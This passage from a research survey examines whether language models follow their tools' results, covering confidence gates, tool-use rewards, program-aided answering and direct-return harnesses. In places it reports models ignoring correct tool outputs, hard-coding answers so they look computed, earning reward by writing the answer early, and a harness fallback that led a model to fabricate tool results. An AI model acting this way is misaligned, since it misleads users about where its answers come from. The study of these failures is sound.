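where n is the number of tokens in the code and pᵢ is the highest probability the model gave to any token at position i. This is the geometric mean of the top probabilities. For a snippet of three tokens with top probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and its cube root is about 0.71.

The monitor compares C with a threshold, which Xu and colleagues set at 0.96. If C is at or above the threshold, the monitor inserts a first-person sentence into the model's reasoning, to the effect that the model has great confidence in the code and should "believe the code execution result". If C is lower, the inserted sentence expresses no confidence in the code and suggests improving it or reconsidering the line of reasoning. The three-token snippet falls well below the threshold, so the model would get the second sentence. The model still writes the answer itself,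 and Xu and colleagues found that it sometimes ignores the advice.

Xu and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it reacts to low probabilities. In a long program, though, a single doubtful token barely changes it. If a program has 100 tokens and the model is certain of all but one, to which it gives 0.5, then C is 0.5^(1/100), or about 0.993, which is above the threshold. It would take six such tokens to bring C below 0.96. A program with one doubtful sign or index can be entirely wrong, and the model can still be told to trust it.

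The formula also uses the highest probability at each position, even when the model wrote a different token. Several of the models choose tokens partly at random, so a model might write a minus sign that it gave a probability of 0.3, while the score uses the 0.6 it gave to a plus sign.

The gate nonetheless raised average accuracy over five sets of problems for all eight models tested, by 4.1 to 7.5 points. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the model with the largest gain and for a typical smaller one.

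| Problem set | SimpleTIR-7B | SimpleTIR-7B with gate | ReTool-32B | ReTool-32B with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 87.4 |
| Minerva | 30.1 | 46.7 | 30.5 | 36.8 |
| Olympiad | 47.4 | 49.2 | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| Average | 56.3 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 69.2 |

The averages give equal weight to problem sets of very different sizes. ReTool's gain comes mostly from the two smallest, where it solved about four more of the 30 AIME problems and about five more of the 40 AMC problems. SimpleTIR's gain comes mostly from Minerva, and without that set the average would be 2.2 points. Xu and colleagues averaged three runs, which is a useful safeguard, since the overall gain from Wang and Vemuri's routing gate for classifying papers disappeared when they ran it five times instead of once.

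The method relies on confidence in the code to indicate whether its return value can be trusted. The earlier finding that C tends to rise with a separate model's score for the reasoning before the code does not show that high-confidence code returns correct values more often. The model that turned 75.625 into 75 by hard-coding a faulty assumption might well have been confident in every token. A direct test would sort code blocks by C and count how many in each group returned the right value, but Xu and colleagues don't report one.

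C probably helps to identify which code results to trust, though the evidence from their threshold experiments is indirect. With a very low threshold, the model is always told to trust the code, and with a very high one it is always told to think again. Accuracy fell in both cases, while thresholds between 0.93 and 0.98 all worked about equally well. If C carried no information, the gate would in effect choose between the two instructions at random, and its accuracy should lie between those two extremes, but it was higher than both.

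Xu and colleagues also report that the gate substantially reduced the share of errors in which the model ignored a correct result from the code. This is weaker evidence for the gate than the gain in accuracy, because an instruction to believe the code would reduce that share even if the gate applied it at the wrong times.

Xu and colleagues tested only code execution, on open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The idea may not transfer to search, since a model can be certain of its query and still receive a false page. The method also requires reading a model's token probabilities and writing into its reasoning, which companies that sell access to closed models often don't allow.

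### Rewards for useful tool calls

Prompts and gates act on a model that is already trained. Reinforcement learning could instead make a model's answers follow its tool results more closely, but a reward that depends only on the final answer mostly fails to do this. Some developers add a bonus for calling a tool, which in the training of DeepEyes was given only when the model also answered correctly. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *FaithEyes* that such a bonus increases the number of calls without making their results more useful.

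Reinforcement learning with tools can also raise accuracy without teaching a model to benefit much from the tools. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) found that training models to crop images mainly stopped the tool from causing errors on questions they could answer without it, and did much less to help them with questions they couldn't already answer. The researchers read 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL could not answer without the tool, either before or after training, and still got wrong with the tool available. The model had never called the tool on 271 of them.

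Hou and colleagues trained their CodeV model with a reward for the tool calls themselves, a method they call Tool-Aware Policy Optimization. The reward for a run is

R = a · (score for the final answer) + b · (average score of the tool calls)

with b smaller than a, so that correctness remains the main goal. To score a call, another vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, receives the question and the returned image and decides whether the image provides any useful evidence for answering. It never sees CodeV's code or reasoning, because early experiments with judging those directly proved unreliable and expensive.

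A crop earns credit if it clearly contains one of several relevant objects, but usually not if it is so large that the object is barely visible. Obvious misuse of the tool earns a negative score. On questions that need no visual search, the score stays near zero unless the model misuses the tool, so that the reward does not encourage pointless calls.

When a partly trained model was trained further with a reward for accuracy alone, it gradually stopped using the tool and averaged 67.5% on perception tests and 51.2% on reasoning tests. The same starting model trained with the full reward averaged 69.7% and 54.2%. CodeV also produced relevant crops more often than its rivals. On HRBench-4K, a set of questions about 4K images, 33.5% of its runs had both a correct answer and a relevant crop, compared with 24.7% for DeepEyes. At 8K resolution, the figures were 13.3% and 6.7%. But CodeV answered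 71.3% of the 8K questions correctly, so on 58% of them it was right without a relevant crop.

This training rewards almost the same behavior that the faithfulness test measures, though with a different judge, so an improvement on that test is expected. The reward does not depend on whether the model uses the crop it receives. In the perturbation test described earlier, irrelevant crops rarely changed CodeV's answers.

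FaithEyes, the model trained by Wang and Xing's team, also learned from a score for useful calls:

tool reward = 1 − (failed calls + unhelpful calls) ÷ all calls

A run with three calls, one of which crashed and one of which cropped the wrong area, earns one third. The judge here is a second copy of the same model that sees only the question and the returned image. The judge's verdict and reason also go into the main model's context, and the harness discards any image the judge finds unhelpful. The main model can therefore retry a crop that missed its target.

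To find out how much each part contributed, the researchers retrained the model without the verdicts in its context, without the helpfulness scores in its reward, and without either. They kept the unhelpful images in these tests instead of discarding them. The three middle columns cover correct runs that returned images, and give the percentage with at least one helpful image.

| Version | V\* | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | Accuracy on perception tests (%) |
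|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.7 | 76.2 | 53.1 | 79.4 |
| No verdicts in context | 78.8 | 57.0 | 15.7 | 77.8 |
| No helpfulness in reward | 75.5 | 40.8 | 9.8 | 78.1 |
| Neither | 72.2 | 33.5 | 4.6 | 76.1 |

At 8K resolution, the share of correct runs with a helpful image rose more than tenfold, yet average accuracy on the perception tests rose only 3.3 points. The models can evidently answer most of these questions without a good crop. At least on these tests, training models to make useful tool calls therefore does more to help people check answers against the evidence than to make the answers correct.

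The team also tried giving the tool reward only when the final answer was correct. Up to 18% of the code then failed to run during training, and the model eventually stopped using the tool. This may be because a good crop on a hard question received no reward if the final answer was wrong, so there was little to reinforce tool use during the model's early failures.

*TACO* rewards a tool call with the model's score after the call minus its score before, and computing this reward requires no judge. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so a call that turns a wrong answer right earns 2.

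Subtracting one score from the other keeps a model from earning reward by writing its answer into its reasoning early, so that both answers come out right. Adding the scores would give that model a reward of 2 without any help from the tool, while subtracting them gives 0. When the researchers trained a version on the sum, its accuracy rose quickly at first and then levelled off below that of ordinary training on final answers.

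When a call turns a right answer wrong, the method penalizes the code and the reasoning after it, but not the sound reasoning before it. When the model had solved the question before the call, the method credits the earlier reasoning rather than the call for the final answer.

*TACO* reports an average of 68.1% over 12 tests, against 62.5% for CodeV, and shorter response times because the model makes fewer needless calls. Some of the advantage over CodeV probably comes from better training examples rather than the new reward. Over a subset of five tests, the full method averaged 72.0%, the version trained on the sum averaged 67.5%, and CodeV's published scores average 66.7%. Ordinary training on the same data would presumably have done at least as well as the version trained on the sum, which already scored slightly higher than CodeV.

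For calculators, a program can check use of the return without a judge or a second answer. *ARCHER* (2026), a training method for small models, scores each run on problems that need a calculator as follows:

tool reward = 0.2 (called the calculator) + 0.2 (each call has its return) + 0.6 (consistent with what the calculator computes)

On problems that don't need a calculator, a run scores 1 if it doesn't call one and 0.8 if it does. Most of the credit depends on agreement with the actual computation, and a separate reward covers the final answer.

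These rewards are given for relevant returns, for better answers after a call, or for agreement with a calculator. None of them tests deference, which requires changing the return to see whether the answer changes with it. Doing this in training would take at least one extra run per problem, and rewarding the model for following whatever value the researchers substituted would teach it to accept false returns. Varlamov and colleagues' paired examples avoid that danger because they vary the return while the preferred answer stays correct, but they depend on the model having some way to tell which return is wrong.

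## Systems that take the answer directly from the executed result

Prompts, gates and training affect how likely a model is to follow what its tools return. A developer can also have the harness report the executed result as the answer, instead of leaving that step to the model. Several research groups proposed this in late 2022 and early 2023 by having models write programs instead of answers, and current agent toolkits offer it as a setting.

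When a system takes its answer directly from the executed result, the reported answer always matches that result. The model still chooses what to execute, and many of the remaining errors come from that choice.

### Programs in place of answers

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had models answer questions by writing Python. One question is how much money Olivia has left if she starts with $23 and buys five bagels for $3 each. The model writes a six-line program. The first three lines record her starting money, the number of bagels and the price of each. The next two calculate what she spent and what remains, and the last stores the result as `answer`.

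The interpreter runs the program once, after the model has finished writing, and the harness reports the value of `answer`, which is 8. The prompt includes a few worked examples of questions paired with programs. Gao and colleagues left the final answers out of these, so the model learns to stop when the program is complete.

In the notation used earlier for tool-integrated reasoning, with z for the program, the method is

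z ~ M(Q)

a = E(z)

In the usual arrangement the second line is a ~ M(Q, Tₙ), and the model samples its answer. Here the program determines the answer.

Gao and colleagues compared this with *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which the model reasons in words and then writes the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, programs raised the accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, from 65.6% to 72.0%. They then replaced one number in each question with a random whole number of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 61.2% with programs and 23.1% with chain-of-thought.

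In a further test, the model wrote a program and then had to work out the program's result itself. It solved 23.2% of the original problems, so the gain came mostly from the interpreter and not from writing code. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) more generally separates turning a question into a plan, which the model does, from executing the plan, which either the model or an external solver can do.

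Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, proposed a very similar method and gave the model a library for solving equations. They point out that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting 50 additions in a row right. With GPT-4, programs raised accuracy from 92.0% to 97.2% on GSM8K, and from 58.2% to 74.0% on FinQA, whose questions about financial tables and text involve much larger numbers.

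*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) is more about whether the stated reasoning produces the answer than about arithmetic. In one of its examples of ordinary chain-of-thought, the model had to work out how many Lego sets a boy has left after selling some. Its reasoning ended with a total of $200, but it answered 0, a number that appears nowhere in the reasoning.

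The method has the model translate each question into a language that has a suitable solver. It uses Python for word problems, and either Python or Datalog, a language for deriving conclusions from facts and rules, for questions that combine several facts. When a user tells a household robot that they have spilled a drink, the model writes only the goal, which is for the can to be in the trash and the user to have a sponge, and planning software works out the eight actions. The method beat chain-of-thought on nine of ten data sets. The average gain was 18.1 points on logical inference, where a single mistake makes the answer wrong, and between 1.9 and 4.4 points on the other three kinds of problem.

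### Where the guarantee stops

Taking the answer directly from the executed result guarantees only that the answer matches the program's output. The model can still translate the question into the wrong program, or write its own assumptions into the program as constants.

Lyu and colleagues use whether a pear would sink in water as an example of a question that combines facts. The model writes the densities of a pear (0.6 g/cm³) and water (1 g/cm³), along with a rule that the pear sinks if it is denser than water. The solver compares the two numbers and returns "No". The model supplies both densities from memory, so if it had written 1.1 for the pear, the solver would have returned "Yes".

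Chen and colleagues read 198 answers marked wrong on numerical questions about financial tables and text. In 47% of them the model had given a variable the wrong value, in 33% it had written the wrong calculation, and in 15% it had done both. They judged the other 5% to be correct. The interpreter could not have prevented any of these errors.

A program may also contain no calculation. If the model has already arrived at $8 as the amount Olivia has left, it can write `answer = 8`, and the harness will report 8 as the executed result even though the interpreter calculated nothing. Changing the question's numbers would reveal this. If Olivia starts with $30, editing the first line of the full program gives the correct $15, but the one-line program has no starting sum to edit. Tampering with the interpreter's output would not reveal it, because the harness reports whatever the interpreter returns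 for either program.

Chen and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they gave the model no worked examples. The model sometimes reasoned in the program's comments, which the interpreter skips, so they made it slightly less likely to write "#", the character that opens a comment in Python. Comments cause another problem in Lyu and colleagues' method, which places an explanation beside each piece of code. Their main experiments did not require the explanation and the code to agree, so a reader who checks only the explanations could approve a program that does something else.

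Many systems send an error message back to the model when its program crashes. In *SymbolLKG* (2026), the model writes constraints for a solver, and the harness returns any errors until the code runs or time runs out. This catches code that the solver can't run, but not missing constraints. If the model forgets to write that three people must have different seats, the code runs without an error, and the solver returns a valid solution to the puzzle without that rule. *SymbolLKG* describes the output as a rigorous proof or a logically valid assignment, which is true of the constraints as the model wrote them.

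*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of solver-based methods generally: a small mistake in translation can ruin the result, and a translation can lose information the problem needs. One response is to generate many programs and report the most common answer. Gao and colleagues raised accuracy on GSM8K from 72.0% to 80.4% this way, using 40 programs per question. Voting helps with occasional errors but not with a misreading that most of the programs share.

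Some systems switch methods when execution fails. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) first translates a problem into strict logic for a solver. If the translation is faulty or the solver finds no unique answer, the system falls back on a looser form of reasoning. This may well produce more correct answers than returning no answer. But if programs succeed on 90% of questions and the model reasons through the rest, only 90% of the answers are guaranteed to follow an executed result, and the remaining questions are probably harder. The harness records which method produced each answer, so it could label them.

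Other systems hand the executed result back to the model for a final step. In one of Chen and colleagues' problems, two trains set off at 11 am and a program calculates that they will meet after 2.05 hours. The answer options are clock times, so the harness adds the program's result to the question and prompts the model to choose one. The model has to convert 2.05 hours into 2 hours and 3 minutes, and it could get this wrong or answer with its own earlier guess instead. Chen and colleagues needed this step for only one of their eight data sets.

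*Logic-LM* (2023) translates the solver's symbolic answer into ordinary language using either fixed rules or a language model. Fixed rules ensure that the final answer follows the solver's result, but a language model could misstate it.

### Tool returns that go straight to the user

Direct return applies the same principle to any tool. CloudWeGo's *ReAct Agent Manual* describes how it works in the Eino toolkit. If a developer marks any tool as direct return, Eino adds a branch after each tool step. The run ends if the model has called a marked tool, and otherwise the model takes its next turn. As the manual describes it, the branch depends only on which tool the model called, so an error message would end the run just as a valid result would.

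Direct return stops the calling model from rewriting a tool's output, but another language model may have written that output. LlamaIndex's *Tools* illustrates the setting with a "query engine" and notes that tools of this type can also wrap other agents. The user gets the tool's exact words, with no assurance that they match a database.

The setting belongs to the tool, so a marked tool always ends the run. A developer in the forum thread *Prevent last LLM call after tool calls* objected to this and suggested letting the model signal, along with its final tool call, that the run should stop. LangChain's *How to let agent return tool results directly* describes a similar approach, which adds a yes-or-no field to the tool's arguments. The model uses the field to indicate whether the user should get the result "without you [the model] seeing what it is". This is more flexible, but the model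 now decides when the guarantee applies, and it must do so before it has any evidence of whether the call worked.

With a *value template*, the model writes the sentence and the harness fills in the value. The model might write "Your balance has fallen to {balance}", and the harness would replace the part in braces with the figure from the bank's database. This keeps the figure exact, but the model can still make a false claim about it. Here the model chose the word "fallen", and the balance may have risen.

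An older, related design inserts the tool's output into the text while the model is still writing. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) calls this *inline* tool use. When the model writes a call in the middle of a sentence, the harness stops the model, runs the tool, inserts the output and lets the model continue. The inserted value is exact, but the model writes everything after it and can contradict it in the next line.

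Their implementation also had a fallback that could undo this design. When a call failed, for example because the calculation was badly formed or the search found nothing, the model wrote the tool's output instead. The harness itself therefore led the model to fabricate results, and a reader would see its guess where a tool's value should be.

### Applying a fixed rule outside the model

Somov and colleagues measured what happens when a tool takes over the last step. They used the test described earlier, in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into a decision and the researchers edit the structure to see whether the model's decision follows. There were four tasks:

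- In RiceChem, the structure is a marking rubric for a chemistry answer, and the grade is the number of items marked true.
- In AVeriTeC, it is a list of yes-or-no answers to questions about a claim, which imply that the claim is supported or refuted.
- In TabFact, it is a query that tests a statement against a table, and running the query gives the verdict.
- In CRUXEval, it is a line-by-line trace of the variables in a short Python function, which implies the function's output.

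F_ID (in-distribution) counts decisions that match the model's own structure, and F_Strong also requires the new decision to match the edit. The gap is F_ID − F_Strong. For example, one CRUXEval function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the correct trace has y = 4 and the output is 8. If the researchers change the trace to y = 7, the output should be 14, and a model that still answers 8 adds to the gap.

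The table gives averages over twelve open models, which range from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The last column divides the gap by F_ID.

| Task | F_ID (%) | F_Strong (%) | Gap (points) | Consistent decisions lost after the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63.3 | 45.6 | 17.7 | 28 |
| AVeriTeC | 69.8 | 45.6 | 24.2 | 35 |
| TabFact | 29.2 | 21.9 | 7.3 | 25 |
| CRUXEval | 46.3 | 22.7 | 23.6 | 51 |

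Somov and colleagues report an average gap of around 18 to 23 points on three of the tasks, apparently excluding the largest model. They describe the gap on TabFact as smaller, but this is mainly because F_ID is low there, and the gap can't exceed F_ID. Llama-3.2 3B scored zero on both measures on TabFact, so it had no gap. As a share of the decisions that were initially consistent, the loss on TabFact is close to the loss on RiceChem.

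On RiceChem, the gap was smaller for larger models, at 6 to 15 points for the largest. On CRUXEval, the gap for Qwen3 models grew with size, from 13 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 58 at 235 billion. A strong model can work out the function's output from the code without the trace. Its answer of 8 is also correct, because the function returns 8 regardless of edits to the trace. The standard prompt did not warn that someone might have edited the trace. If a teacher had just corrected a rubric, however, ignoring the correction would be a mistake.

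The models also followed edits that made a correct structure wrong more often than edits that repaired a wrong one. This is a problem for the teacher, whose edits are nearly always repairs. The comparison may be biased against the models, though, because the structures that need repair presumably come from harder questions.

In the tool version, the model fills in the structure and then calls a tool that applies the rule. For RiceChem, the model passes a list such as [True, False, …] and the tool does the counting. Across eight models, the gap fell below 0.03 in most cases, including every model on AVeriTeC. The exceptions were small models. On RiceChem, the gap was still 0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B, apparently because they struggled to copy the rubric into a valid call. The smallest Llama model failed completely on CRUXEval. The size of the improvement is less certain than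 the final gap, because the paper reports two different gaps for Qwen3-8B on AVeriTeC before the tool, 0.63 and 0.41.

This result is weaker evidence about deference than it looks, because Somov and colleagues define the model's decision in the tool version as the value the tool returns. The model writes nothing afterwards, so its score can fall only if it copies the structure wrongly into the call. The experiment shows that most models can copy an edited list. It can't show whether they would then report the tool's result in their own words, which is where the models in earlier sections overrode their tools.

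Adding the tool also can't explain the original gap, because it removes two possible causes at once. The tool does the calculation and prevents the model from writing a different answer. Somov and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the difficulty of applying the rule mentally, but on CRUXEval they conclude that capable models actively bypassed the trace. The growth of the gap with model size favours bypassing on CRUXEval, as a model that can follow Python code is unlikely to double 7 incorrectly. Having the tool return its verdict before the model writes the answer would separate the two explanations.

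Taking the decision from the tool did not make the answers more accurate. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Task | No structure | Structure, model decides | Structure, tool decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 27 | 28 | 29 |
| AVeriTeC | 82 | 59 | 50 |
| TabFact | 41 | 49 | 28 |
| CRUXEval | not given | 40 | 30 |

On three of the four tasks, accuracy fell by 9 to 21 points when the tool determined the answer, probably because the structures were often wrong. The model can reach the right answer despite a faulty query or trace, but the tool applies the rule to whatever it receives. Malformed calls may also account for some of the loss.

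Somov and colleagues tried two ways of closing the gap while leaving the decision to the model. The first was to tell the model that someone might have edited the structure and that it should trust the structure over the original question. A stronger version called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". Results varied widely. On RiceChem, the stronger version raised F_Strong from 0.52 to 0.63 for Qwen3-8B but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B. They call the improvements limited, which is fair for these two models, but some larger models improved substantially on AVeriTeC. Qwen3-32B rose from 0.50 to 0.76 and Llama-3.1-70B from 0.59 to 0.75, while Qwen3-235B fell from 0.10 to 0.01.

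The second was direct preference optimization, which trained the models to prefer answers that followed the edit over answers that ignored it. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.52 to 0.73 on RiceChem. Scores for the other seven combinations of model and task changed by −0.02 to +0.12, and the largest gain may be noise because it varied so much between training runs. On AVeriTeC, training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 63% to 92% without making it more likely to follow an edit.

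### Correcting the text afterwards

Another design lets the model write its whole answer and then uses a tool to check it. The simplest version recalculates the arithmetic in the model's written reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that this raised Codex's accuracy on GSM8K from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% when the model wrote a program. They attribute the smaller gain to the correction step's rigid search for equations, which misses many errors.

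Jacovi and colleagues compared two methods that use a search engine to check a model's output. RARR writes questions about each claim in the draft, searches for the answers, and revises any claim they contradict. Check & Fix, their own method, runs a search for each step of the reasoning and asks the model whether the results support it. Neither guarantees that the final answer will match the search results, because a language model judges whether they conflict and writes the revision.

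Jacovi and colleagues ran 342 experiments with four models of the time, including GPT-3, on two sets of factual questions and two sets of arithmetic questions. Correcting a draft with a search engine worked better than searching while writing. With a calculator, neither approach was clearly better. The researchers suspect that models learn from internet text how to plan a calculation but not how to plan a search.

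Neither approach reliably beat having no tool. A strategy without tools came first in ten of the 16 pairings of model and question set. The tool strategies also required the model to read 5 to 10 times as much text and write 2 to 5 times as much. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so the ranking may no longer hold.

In their analysis of 50 errors, about 80% of those made with a calculator came from giving the tool the wrong input, and about 20% came from drawing the wrong conclusion after using it correctly. Direct return could have prevented only the second kind. With a search engine, the shares were about 60% and 30%, and the remaining 10% came from bad search results.

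### When direct return is the wrong choice

Direct return makes the system exactly as accurate as the tool. If q is the share of returns that are right, its accuracy is q. Suppose that a model which reads the return first replaces a wrong return with the right answer at a rate c, and replaces a right return with a wrong answer at a rate s. Its accuracy is

q(1 − s) + (1 − q)c

which is higher than q when c ÷ s is greater than q ÷ (1 − q). If the tool is right 99% of the time, the model has to be 99 times better at fixing wrong returns than it is prone to spoiling right ones. If the tool is right 70% of the time, the model has to be only about 2.3 times better. Direct return therefore suits a calculator or a well-kept database, given correct inputs, and suits a web search badly.

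A direct-return system can't detect a broken tool. The altered code executor described earlier misled newer models on about a third of problems, and a direct-return system would have returned the wrong result on all of them. After a failed lookup, such a system can't invent a bank balance, but it will pass a garbled string to the user without comment. A harness should therefore check that the tool's output has the right form before sending it to the user. If it doesn't, the harness should have the model write the final answer or send a fixed message instead.

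Direct return also fails when a question needs more than one tool result. An example in LangChain's documentation asks for both 3 + 5 and 4 × 7. If the addition tool has direct return switched on and the model makes one call at a time, the run ends after returning 8 and the user never gets 28. A program avoids this because it can combine several values before printing.

Some questions don't fit into a program. Chen and colleagues expected programs to suit commonsense questions poorly and left them to chain-of-thought. Lyu and colleagues gained an average of 4.0 points on questions that combine several facts, like the one about the pear, but on those questions the solver does little more than compare facts the model supplies from memory.

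Finally, program-aided systems run code that nobody has reviewed, and Chen and colleagues note that such code could, for example, delete a folder. They prevented this by blocking imports of any library they had not loaded in advance. This worked for mathematics but, they acknowledge, could rule out programs that other tasks need.
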